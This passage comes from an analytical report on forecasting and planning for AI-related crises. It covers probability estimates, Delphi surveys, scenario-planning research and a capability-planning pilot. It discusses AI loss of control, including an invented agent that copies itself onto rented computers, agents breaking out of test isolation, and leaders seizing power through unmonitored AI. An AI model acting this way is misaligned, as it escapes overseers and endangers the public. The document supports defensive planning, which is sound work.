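The difference of 0.15 is the probability of getting both, which the simple sum counts twice. Treating the two as independent doesn't work either, because it puts the chance of at least one at 1 − 0.70 × 0.78, or about 0.45, and the chance of both at less than 0.07. A city that sized its emergency staff on that assumption would be unprepared more than half the time when both occurred.

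Recording the mechanism helps a forecaster see which probabilities depend on each other and compare remedies. Halving the chance of a technical crisis would lower the probability of backlash from 0.22 to 0.16. Reducing the chance that a technical crisis leads to backlash from 0.5 to 0.3, perhaps through emergency payments and a quick public explanation, would lower it by the same amount. The first remedy would also lower the probability of at least one crisis from 0.37 to about 0.24, while the second would leave it unchanged.

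Engineers have discovered such links through accidents. Slovic and colleagues report that one fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five nominally separate emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran close together.

### What one warning sign is worth

A planner also has to change an estimate when a sign appears. Suppose a planner puts the chance that an insider seizure is under way in an organisation at 2 percent. Then its leader demands unmonitored access to the most capable AI systems. The planner thinks such a demand is five times as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't.

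The rule for combining the two is easiest with odds. A probability of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The sign multiplies them by five, which gives 5 to 49, and so the new probability is

5 / (5 + 49) = 0.093

or about 9 percent. Counting cases leads to the same answer. In 1,000 organisations like this one, 20 have a plotter. If half of the plotters make the demand, that is 10 of them. If a tenth of the 980 honest leaders make it too, that is 98, so only 10 of the 108 leaders who make the demand are plotting.

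A planner who accused every leader who made this demand would be wrong ten times out of eleven. A discreet audit would still make sense at 9 percent, because an unnecessary audit does far less harm than a successful seizure. The result depends as much on the starting probability as on the demand. If the starting probability had been 4 percent, as for coup attempts in an average country and year, the same demand would have raised it to 17 percent.

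A second sign of the same strength would raise the 9 percent to 34 percent if the two signs were independent, but often they aren't. A leader may demand unmonitored access and switch off the logs for a single innocent reason, such as worry about lawsuits, in which case the two signs should count as one.

A planner can call evidence "five times as likely" under an insider seizure only after choosing what to compare the seizure with, and the typology can help by naming the alternatives. Unexplained use of a company's computers may be much more likely under an insider seizure than in normal business, but equally likely under a theft by outside criminals. It should then raise the planner's estimates for both classes without favouring either. The factor of five is still a judgement, and the planner can't check it against past seizures by AI company leaders because no comparable set exists.

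### One model or several

Political scientists have far more data on older kinds of crisis, so they can test whether it helps to forecast each kind separately. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, did this in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), which covers instability worldwide from 1955 to 2003. Jack Goldstone and colleagues matched each country that became unstable with three in the same region that stayed stable that year, and looked for differences between them two years earlier.

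Their model used only four factors: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in several neighbouring countries, and discrimination by the state. It separated unstable countries from stable ones with more than 80 percent accuracy. It worked for both civil wars and the collapse of democracies, even though a democracy can collapse without any fighting. The type of regime mattered most, and partial democracies with bitter factional politics had by far the highest risk.

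The result counts against sorting by mechanism, at least for long-range warnings. If the same conditions precede several kinds of crisis, a forecaster can predict crises well without knowing which kind is coming. AI-related crises may also share conditions. Very rapid progress, for example, could make insider seizure, backlash and interstate conflict all more likely.

An accuracy of 80 percent is also less impressive outside a matched sample, because instability is rare in the real world. Suppose 5 of 160 countries will become unstable, and a model correctly classifies 80 percent of each group. It will flag 4 of the 5, but also 31 of the other 155. Only 4 of its 35 warnings, or about 11 percent, will be right.

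Drew Bowlsby and colleagues showed in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020) that the model was most accurate in the decade from 1995, which Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and much less accurate in more recent years. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. If the causes of ordinary instability can shift within ten years, estimates for AI-related crises may go out of date even faster.

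Other forecasters have had some success with separate models. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Andreas Beger, Cassy Dorff and Michael Ward, 2016) combines seven models to predict when a leader will lose power in breach of a country's rules, whether through a coup or a revolt. Each model is built around a theme, such as protest or internal conflict, and is weighted by how well it predicted cases that the researchers had held back. The combination was more accurate than they could expect from any single model. ViEWS, an early-warning system that Håvard Hegre and colleagues described in 2019, also makes separate forecasts for fighting that involves a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians.

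Each approach may suit a different task. Forecasters can use slow-changing conditions to identify a country at risk of some kind of trouble, but someone choosing between sending mediators and protecting civilians needs to know which kind. Beger and colleagues also forecast a single outcome while modeling the routes to it separately. The AI equivalent would combine models of misuse, loss of control and cascading failure into one forecast of, for example, a long shutdown of essential services.

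In the most direct test of theory against statistics, Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis reported in 2020 that a small model based on theories of how disputes escalate predicted civil wars better than models with many more variables. A year later, Beger, Richard Morgan and Ward re-examined the work and found that this advantage depended on an unusual way of smoothing the curves used to measure accuracy. With the standard method, the other models did better. Understanding how a crisis unfolds therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can predict it well.

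None of these studies concerns AI or compares forecasts based on mechanism classes with forecasts based on actors or harms. They do suggest testing any advantage on events the forecasters had not seen, since Goldstone's and Blair's results both looked strongest under conditions the researchers chose themselves.

### Conditional trees

The chain from the water attack to the rift needs probabilities for its links. For illustration, suppose the attack has a probability of 0.2. If it happens, a revolt follows with probability 0.3, the revolt leads to the hurried law with probability 0.3, and the law causes the rift with probability 0.2. The whole chain then has a probability of

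0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0036

or about one in 280. Each link seems believable, which makes it easy to forget how unlikely the full story is. The rift could still be much more likely than that, because other routes lead to it.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, has developed a way to choose which links to ask about. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Tegan McCaslin and colleagues describe interviews that begin with a distant outcome, in their case human extinction caused by AI by 2100. An expert names an event that could happen much sooner, perhaps by 2030, and that would greatly change their estimate of how likely the outcome is. The expert then estimates how likely the event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Next, the interviewer asks the expert to suppose that the event has happened and say what would matter after that, so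 that the answers form a tree.

A small invented example shows how this can separate useful questions from merely interesting ones. A planner gives insider seizure by 2035 a 4 percent chance and considers two questions about 2028:

| Question about 2028 | Chance of "yes" | Seizure if "yes" | Seizure if "no" | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will one leader control a top AI system with no outside logging? | 10% | 22% | 2% | 3.6 points |
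| Will a model pass a certain mathematics test? | 50% | 5% | 3% | 1 point |

For the first question, the average change is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 percentage points. The answer will probably be "no", but the question is still worth more than the test, which people may argue about constantly.

FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, to produce 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were, meaning how much an answer would change their minds. Questions that would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. This is good evidence for choosing questions through structured interviews, though a sample of eight is small. It isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because the superforecasters could be wrong about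 what should change their minds.

The trees fit a typology of mechanisms well because a mechanism is already a series of steps. FRI's experts named the events without needing a typology, but a planner could use the classes afterward to check whether the interviews had missed a route.

### Current estimates

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides the broadest recent set of numbers. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Participants rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

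For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it could cause in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. They gave separate estimates for business as usual and for a world in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

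The study used the MIT domains, so its risks match the crisis classes only loosely.

| Class | Nearest risk in the study | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With precautions | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider seizure | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 11% | Includes lawful concentration of wealth |
| Backlash | None | – | – | Inequality and unemployment could cause it |
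| Regulatory fragmentation | Governance failure | About 14% | At least 5% | Concerns weak or slow rules |
| Interstate conflict | Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Concerns unsafe systems, not war |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | Includes harm with no sudden crisis |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% | Includes weapons used by states |
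| Cascading failure | Multi-agent risks | – | At least 5% | Includes collusion and conflict between AI systems |

The highest estimate under business as usual was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities. That category has no row in the table because it combines misuse, loss of control and accidents.

A planner can't add these figures to get the probability of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and nobody asked the experts to estimate that probability directly. For three of the risks (power centralization, competitive dynamics, and cyberattacks and weapons), it could be anywhere from 21 percent, if the first two occurred only alongside the third, to 55.6 percent, if no two ever occurred together.

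The levels may also have influenced the answers. Someone who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels gives each 20, and the highest estimates for catastrophe are close to that. Partition dependence would produce this pattern and would also help explain why no risk fell below 5 percent even with precautions. The experts did more than split their points evenly, because they gave different risks different numbers. A follow-up could ask some of them for the chance of catastrophe without showing the other four levels, and see whether the estimates fall.

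According to the study, the participants know about AI risk but have no proven record as forecasters. Experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralization, 12.1 to 24.8 percent, reflects only how much the average might vary with a different group of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right were correct only 73 percent of the time.

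Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. These are compatible with the higher estimates, because one tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the higher estimates used a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which need not involve any deaths. The difference in thresholds could account for much of the gap.

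The change between the two columns may be more useful than either column alone. With precautions, the experts' estimate fell from almost 17 percent to 7 for competitive dynamics, but only from 18 to 11 for power centralization. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to keep its benefits. But each expert had to imagine the precautions, so two who gave the same estimate may have had different policies in mind.

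### Questions that match the classes

Forecasting websites can update their numbers daily, which a Delphi study can't. But their questions need outcomes that a judge can verify, so they tend to be about harm rather than mechanism. The Delphi study compares its results with a question on one such site, Metaculus, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The answer could be "yes" because of misuse, loss of control or a cascading failure, so a planner couldn't use the forecast to decide which one to prepare for. Metaculus has also asked whether China will invade Taiwan. That question is closer to describing a single class of crisis, but most ways an invasion could happen have nothing to do with AI.

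The Delphi study has no estimate for backlash and only poor substitutes for the other three social classes. Planners who want better numbers could put questions like these to forecasters:

- **Backlash:** Will at least 100,000 workers in one country strike before 2028 with limits on AI among their official demands? Union announcements would settle this, though the question would miss riots and blockades.
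- **Regulatory fragmentation:** Before 2028, will a company tell a court that two governments have given it binding orders about the same AI system and that it can't obey both? Court records are public, but a company might exaggerate the conflict to escape one of the orders.
- **Interstate conflict:** Will a government announce before 2030 that another state has physically attacked one of its data centres? This would leave out covert sabotage, which is the form that Hendrycks and colleagues expect first.
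- **Insider seizure:** Before 2030, will a court or legislature in a large democracy find that an official or executive used AI to take powers they did not lawfully hold?

The last question would detect a failed seizure but could miss a successful one, because the new ruler might control the court. No wording can fully remove this flaw. Forecasters would do better to ask about earlier steps, such as whether a government has removed the outside auditors from its largest AI project, because somebody independent could still check the answer.

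## Judging whether the typology improves planning

Well-chosen forecasting questions are of little use to a government unless they improve its plans. If a typology of mechanisms works, planners who use it should overlook fewer kinds of crisis, make better decisions about what to buy and rehearse, and respond faster when a crisis happens. Researchers could test this by giving half of the planning teams the seven classes and the other half a plain list, then running every team through the same surprise exercises. Judges who didn't know which teams had the typology would count the problems each plan had missed, rate the decisions, and time how long it took someone with authority to take charge.

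The test would need many teams. Suppose the exercises contain 20 hidden problems, and teams with the plain list spot 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the typology raised the average to 14, researchers would need about 36 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few governments could spare 72 planning teams. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that compare scenario planning with other methods or with no method. These experiments don't compare different ways of sorting the scenarios.

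### Experiments on scenario planning

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. In one of them, Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. That would be an improvement if they had been overconfident, but a range can also be too wide to be useful. The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question twice.

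Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) did have a control group and seemed to find the opposite. Its 186 students read two scenarios, one or none, then forecast subjects such as world population over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one. The two results may be compatible, because students can feel sure they understand a problem and still give a wide range. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference could also come from the other study's lack of a control group or from how well the students knew the subject.

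The third experiment concerned framing bias, the tendency to choose differently between the same options when their wording changes. For example, a manager may like a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan when it is described as losing 400. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so they may have given higher marks because they had enjoyed the exercise or worked hard on it.

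Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students. They ran one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were considering investments for the next 30 years. The agencies invited people who knew the region, including heads of transport companies and government planners. Each expert answered a survey beforehand, spent the morning on one scenario and answered the survey again. In the afternoon the experts compared all the scenarios and answered the survey a third time.

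In the first workshop, the experts changed 55 percent of their 343 judgements between the first and last surveys. In the second, at a port, experts changed 69 percent of 285. But overall confidence hardly changed, rising at the port from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Some people became more confident and others less, so scenarios did not reliably reduce overconfidence.

The experts did change which investments they preferred. Of all the judgements they changed after the morning session at the port, 47 percent became more favourable, compared with 63 percent of those about investments that suited the expert's scenario. If this carries over to AI, officials who rehearse only cyberattacks will tend to favour spending on cyber defence, even if another kind of crisis is more likely. A typology could help by making sure that they rehearse other classes of crisis too.

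The experts who were completely certain changed only 37 percent of their judgements, compared with 71 percent for the group as a whole. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this may partly be an artefact, since someone already certain that an investment is good can't become more favourable towards it.

The third workshop produced the most useful result for crisis planners. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. Before the scenarios, they recommended building specific projects, the least flexible strategy, in 65 percent of cases. Afterward, this fell to 50 percent, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. A government that doesn't know which AI crisis is coming might similarly prefer a reserve of trained staff to equipment that suits only one crisis.

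Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. Some of the changes might therefore have come from a day's discussion with other experts rather than from the scenarios. Their statistical test for the third workshop also treated the 351 answers before and 351 after as independent, although they came from the same 27 people, who each gave 13 answers both times. One persuasive speaker could have moved many of those answers at once, so the test overstates how certain the result is.

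Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, tested whether imagining different futures changes how people act. Players ran a simulated business whose strategy stopped working after several rounds. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had worked very well for a player. This experiment comes closer to measuring results than the others do, but its designers built the game so that switching was correct. In a real crisis, a team might abandon a good plan too early.

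The way a workshop begins can also affect the scenarios it produces. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which first giving managers, executives and postgraduates a realistic but one-sided view of the business environment could dramatically alter the scenarios they developed. A facilitator who opens with the breach at Hugging Face should therefore expect many scenarios about escaped agents. A list of classes might counteract this effect, though none of these studies tested one.

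### What happens outside the workshop

Better judgement in a workshop should lead to better results, but researchers have rarely measured those results. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario about a deregulated, global market convinced managers at UPS to invest in retail locations. That is evidence that the scenario influenced them, but nobody knows what they would have done without it. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature as full of such success stories, which are scientifically very weak.

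Phadnis and colleagues cite an earlier field study that found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful firms may have more money to spend on scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues add that firms often keep their strategy methods private, that each practitioner works differently, and that many things besides the plan affect how a decision turns out.

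An organisation's readiness to listen also matters, because a ministry that has already decided not to act won't benefit much from either a typology or a list. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a scenario exercise that succeeded with one that failed, and reports that interviews beforehand can help identify a receptive organisation. Its explanation involves strategic inertia, in which managers defend a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or pass it to someone else. With only two cases, the comparison can suggest what to ask in those interviews but can't establish how often the answers predict success.

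### The capability-planning pilot

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether classes of AI crisis are useful to a government. They would start planning from what a government must be able to do, instead of the usual ranking of risks by likelihood and impact, because experts disagree too much about AI for the ranking to be reliable. For example, officials could work out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need, without estimating how likely this was.

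The pilot has four threat classes: loss of control, power concentration, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. Power concentration is close to insider seizure, and many of the biological and cyber scenarios would count as misuse. The pilot has no separate class for backlash, regulatory fragmentation, interstate conflict or cascading failure.

Within each class, the team varied the scenarios along three yes-or-no axes, which it chose from a set of six.

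| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI capability in few hands? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Is the AI capability in few hands? |
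| AI and cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the AI capability in few hands? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes give 2³ = 8 combinations per class, or 32 in all. When several published scenarios fitted one combination, the team chose the most severe. The team wanted to collect scenarios that differed as much as possible, and to state the axes so that critics could see what the set might be missing.

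The team then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters assess a capability in each scenario by answering five questions. In the invented example below, an AI agent has copied itself onto rented computers in three countries, and the capability is cutting off its computing power.

| Question | Possible answers | Answer in the example |
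|---|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no | No, because no law allows such an order overnight |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no | Yes |
| How effective would it be? | 1 to 3 | 3, because it would stop the agent |
| How much harm would it do to others? | 1 to 3 | 2, because hospitals use the same computers |

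The raters keep these answers separate rather than combining them into one score. A government chooses a decision rule that reflects its goals, then counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies the rule. Suppose the escaped agent threatens a global catastrophe but not human extinction (level 2 of 3 on the team's severity scale).

| Rule | A capability passes if | Does the example pass? |
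|---|---|---|
| No regret | It is needed, effectiveness is at least 2 and harm to others at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness is 3 and harm to others at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and harm to others is 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | The response would fail without it, and effectiveness is at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | It passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario of severity 3 | No |

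The capabilities ranked in nearly the same order under most of the rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start on these before deciding how much risk it will accept. The exception was the rule for decisive capabilities, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed models passed in 32 percent. Meetings between agencies were useful in almost every scenario but rarely ended the crisis by themselves.

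Some of this agreement arises because the rules overlap. A needed capability that passes "do no harm" or "decisive only" must also pass "no regret", and anything that passes "worst case" must also pass "load-bearing". A fairer test would include a rule with a very different aim, such as buying whatever saves the most lives per pound.

The classes differed in how much a government could improvise. The gap between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those a government could use without preparation was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration. It was 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyber, where public health agencies and cyber defence teams already exist. This supports keeping loss of control and insider seizure as separate classes, since officials who wait for either to begin may have no legal power to act.

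Loss-of-control scenarios also needed many capabilities at once, in some cases 12 of the 13 that the team rated. If a government had a 90 percent chance of getting each of 12 independent capabilities to work, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. Acquiring only half of them might achieve very little. One power-concentration scenario, about winning a race to build human-level AI, needed none of the 13. Either the list lacks the right capability, or the scenario is a long-term problem that an emergency response can't solve.

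### Variation within the classes

Mengesha and colleagues report that the number of indispensable capabilities per scenario varied about as much within a class as between classes. Of all the results, this one most weakens the case for a typology. Suppose three scenarios in one class need 2, 6 and 10 capabilities, and three in another need 4, 8 and 12. The class averages, 6 and 8, differ by only 2, while scenarios within each class differ by as much as 8, so knowing the class does little to help an official estimate how many capabilities a scenario needs. They infer that the axes matter more to planners than the class names do.

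That inference may be too strong. The team chose scenarios that differed as much as possible within each class, which would increase the variation there. Real crises in one class might be more alike. The axes also differed between classes, so a comparison can't fully separate the effect of a class from the effect of its axes. Rating all four classes on the same three axes would make this possible. "AI and biology" and "AI and cyber" are also fields of activity, so the pilot didn't compare mechanisms in the strict sense.

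Even so, the result is a reason for planners not to buy equipment based on a class name. In the pilot, the class seems to give some indication of whether a government must prepare in advance, but what it has to prepare may depend on details such as who controls the AI.

All the results are preliminary. Members of the research team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each, and had to guess how well governments would do things no government has tried. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, and either way some of the 32 combinations must be empty. With 28 scenarios, the full table would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 cells and require up to 9,100 answers from each rater. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models as raters but accept that someone must first check them against human experts. The team presents its numbers as illustrations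 of the method, and a government should not base a budget on them.

### Preparing for one hazard or for all

The pilot is an attempt at a compromise in an older dispute between hazard-specific and all-hazards planning. Hazard-specific planning prepares for a particular event, for instance by stockpiling an influenza drug. All-hazards planning provides resources that help in almost any disaster, such as a command centre, spare staff and reliable communications. A typology can encourage hazard-specific planning if every class gets its own plan, budget and committee.

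An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues write that the preparations failed to anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which was central to COVID-19. The planners had the right broad class, a pandemic, but missing this one detail made their response ineffective. A finer typology would have helped only if it had included asymptomatic spread. A later official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how risks depend on each other.

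In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security derived its list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Suppose a bomb squad is useful only in those 12. It would score 80 percent if every scenario counted equally, but 25 percent if the score were averaged across four classes, one for terrorism and one for each of the other three scenarios. Sorting the scenarios into classes makes the imbalance obvious, but it also replaces one set of hidden weights with another, much as dividing a class changes people's probability estimates.

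Neither case proves that all-hazards planning works better. Spare staff can't contain an escaped AI agent if the government has no power to disconnect it. Suppose a general measure would prevent 30 percent of the damage from any crisis, while a specific measure at the same price would prevent 80 percent of the damage from one class of crisis and none from the others. If all crises do equal damage, the specific measure is better only when more than 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5 percent of crises belong to that class. A planner with seven classes will seldom expect one class to make up that large a share. The specific measure may still be worth buying if its class does far more damage than the others, or if no general measure would work against that class.

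The pilot's containment measures may be an example. Every rated capability that was needed only in the most severe scenarios was a way to contain computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A government could therefore start with coordination, which helped across the classes, and add a short list of containment powers as insurance. It would have to revise the list regularly to keep it from becoming outdated like the American scenarios, which kept shaping preparations long after the threats had changed.

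### Joining scenarios to forecasts

A government that can't afford every measure has to decide which scenarios deserve attention now. In September 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Naval War College held a game about a respiratory epidemic spreading through cities. According to Lawfare, the game identified important decisions but gave officials no usable probabilities. Officials could have treated it as a warning or as another unlikely scenario.

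Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue that planners should combine scenarios with forecasts, because scenarios give too wide a view of the future and forecasts give too narrow a view. Planners would start with several scenarios for the distant future and write a cluster of short-term questions for each. Forecasters would then give each question a probability and update it as events unfold.

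Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050, in which the country triumphs, rises, stagnates or collapses. For the first, they suggest asking whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. One answer would mean little by itself, but if forecasts on all the questions moved in the same direction, the United States might have reason to reconsider its strategy.

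Each question has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will society depend too much on AI?" fails this test, but a cluster on cascading failure would be well served by "Before July 2027, will a failure at one AI supplier stop card payments in at least two countries for six hours?", which passes. The questions in a cluster should also differ from each other, so that one misleading sign has less influence, and some should have possible answers that would count against the scenario.

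American intelligence agencies have used lists of warning signs since the 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock see two main advantages in question clusters. Analysts can't stretch a precise question to fit the future they expect, and a forecast can change before the event happens. If the estimated chance of the payment failure rose from 5 to 20 percent, banks could arrange a second supplier without waiting for the first to fail.

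The best forecasters in a tournament for the US intelligence community scored 30 percent better than career CIA analysts with access to secret information, according to Scoblic and Tetlock. Tetlock led the forecasters' team, so this isn't an independent assessment. Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that forecasts for events three to five years away become hard to distinguish from guessing, which is why the clusters use nearer events. But somebody still has to judge what those events imply about the distant scenario, and the tournament didn't test that step.

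At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) applied a simplified version to AI in *Future Indices*. They wrote three scenarios for 2025, based on whether tensions between the United States and China would rise and whether the AI industry would boom. They left out a fourth, in which both declined, because experts thought it unlikely. They divided each scenario into trends, found statistics for each trend, and asked a crowd of forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict them.

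The team wanted to know where the crowd expected a break with the past. It divided the difference between the crowd's forecast and a projection of earlier data by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval. For trade between the United States and China in 2021, the crowd's forecast was $142 billion below the projection and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142 / 156, or about 0.9. Combining this with visas, public opinion and military flights gave

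(0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.6

for rising tensions. Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

A simple average of the trends for each scenario would have led to a different conclusion. The departure for remote software jobs was 5.2, far larger than any other figure, and more remote work was a sign of the third scenario, in which tensions fall and AI booms. If signs against a scenario count as negative, that scenario scores

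(−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 5.2) / 5 = 0.86

while the other two score about 0.33 and −0.86. One statistic about remote jobs, in a pandemic year, would have decided the result. Page and colleagues chose not to combine the trends into a single score because errors in selecting and weighting them would grow. Anyone who builds clusters for the seven classes should do the same, or at least check whether removing one question changes the order.

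Page and colleagues described the project as a proof of concept and had no results on accuracy yet. Their method at least makes it easier to see where people disagree. For example, two officials may argue about whether a conflict between states is coming but agree on what to do if trade falls below a certain level.

### A test for planners

A planner can test whether the classes are useful without waiting for a crisis or running an experiment with 72 teams. The planner takes a real or invented event, moves it to another class, and checks whether that changes what people watch, what they buy or who responds.

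| Event and change of class | What to watch | Who responds | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face: misuse instead of loss of control | Suspicious customers instead of gaps in test isolation | Police as well as the developer's engineers | Identity checks instead of stronger isolation |
| Attacks on South Korean banks: interstate conflict instead of misuse | A rival state's military and diplomatic moves as well as sales of stolen data | Intelligence agencies and diplomats as well as police | The same backups and network defences |
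| An AI supplier's failure stops hospital bookings for three days: loss of control instead of cascading failure | An agent's logs instead of dependence on the supplier | Engineers in both cases | The same paper records and spare staff |

Two teams should work separately from the same description of an event, with each team given a different class for it. Neither team should know that the other's label differs, because people may invent differences if they think the planner expects them. If the teams' answers hardly differ over ten or so events, a plain list is enough. If the answers differ only between some classes, the planner can merge the rest.

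The teams should then keep the class the same and change one detail, such as whether anyone intended the harm. If this changes more answers than changing the class does, the detail is a better basis for sorting crises, and the pilot's results suggest it might be. The test can't show whether a changed answer is better, so the planner still has to try both responses in an exercise.

People will sometimes choose the wrong class at first. Players in RAND's games, for example, struggled to tell protest from foreign influence. In the Korean case, backups and network defences are worth buying under either label, so the banks needn't wait for investigators to identify the attacker. The decision to blame another government does depend on the label, so officials should delay it until they have better evidence.
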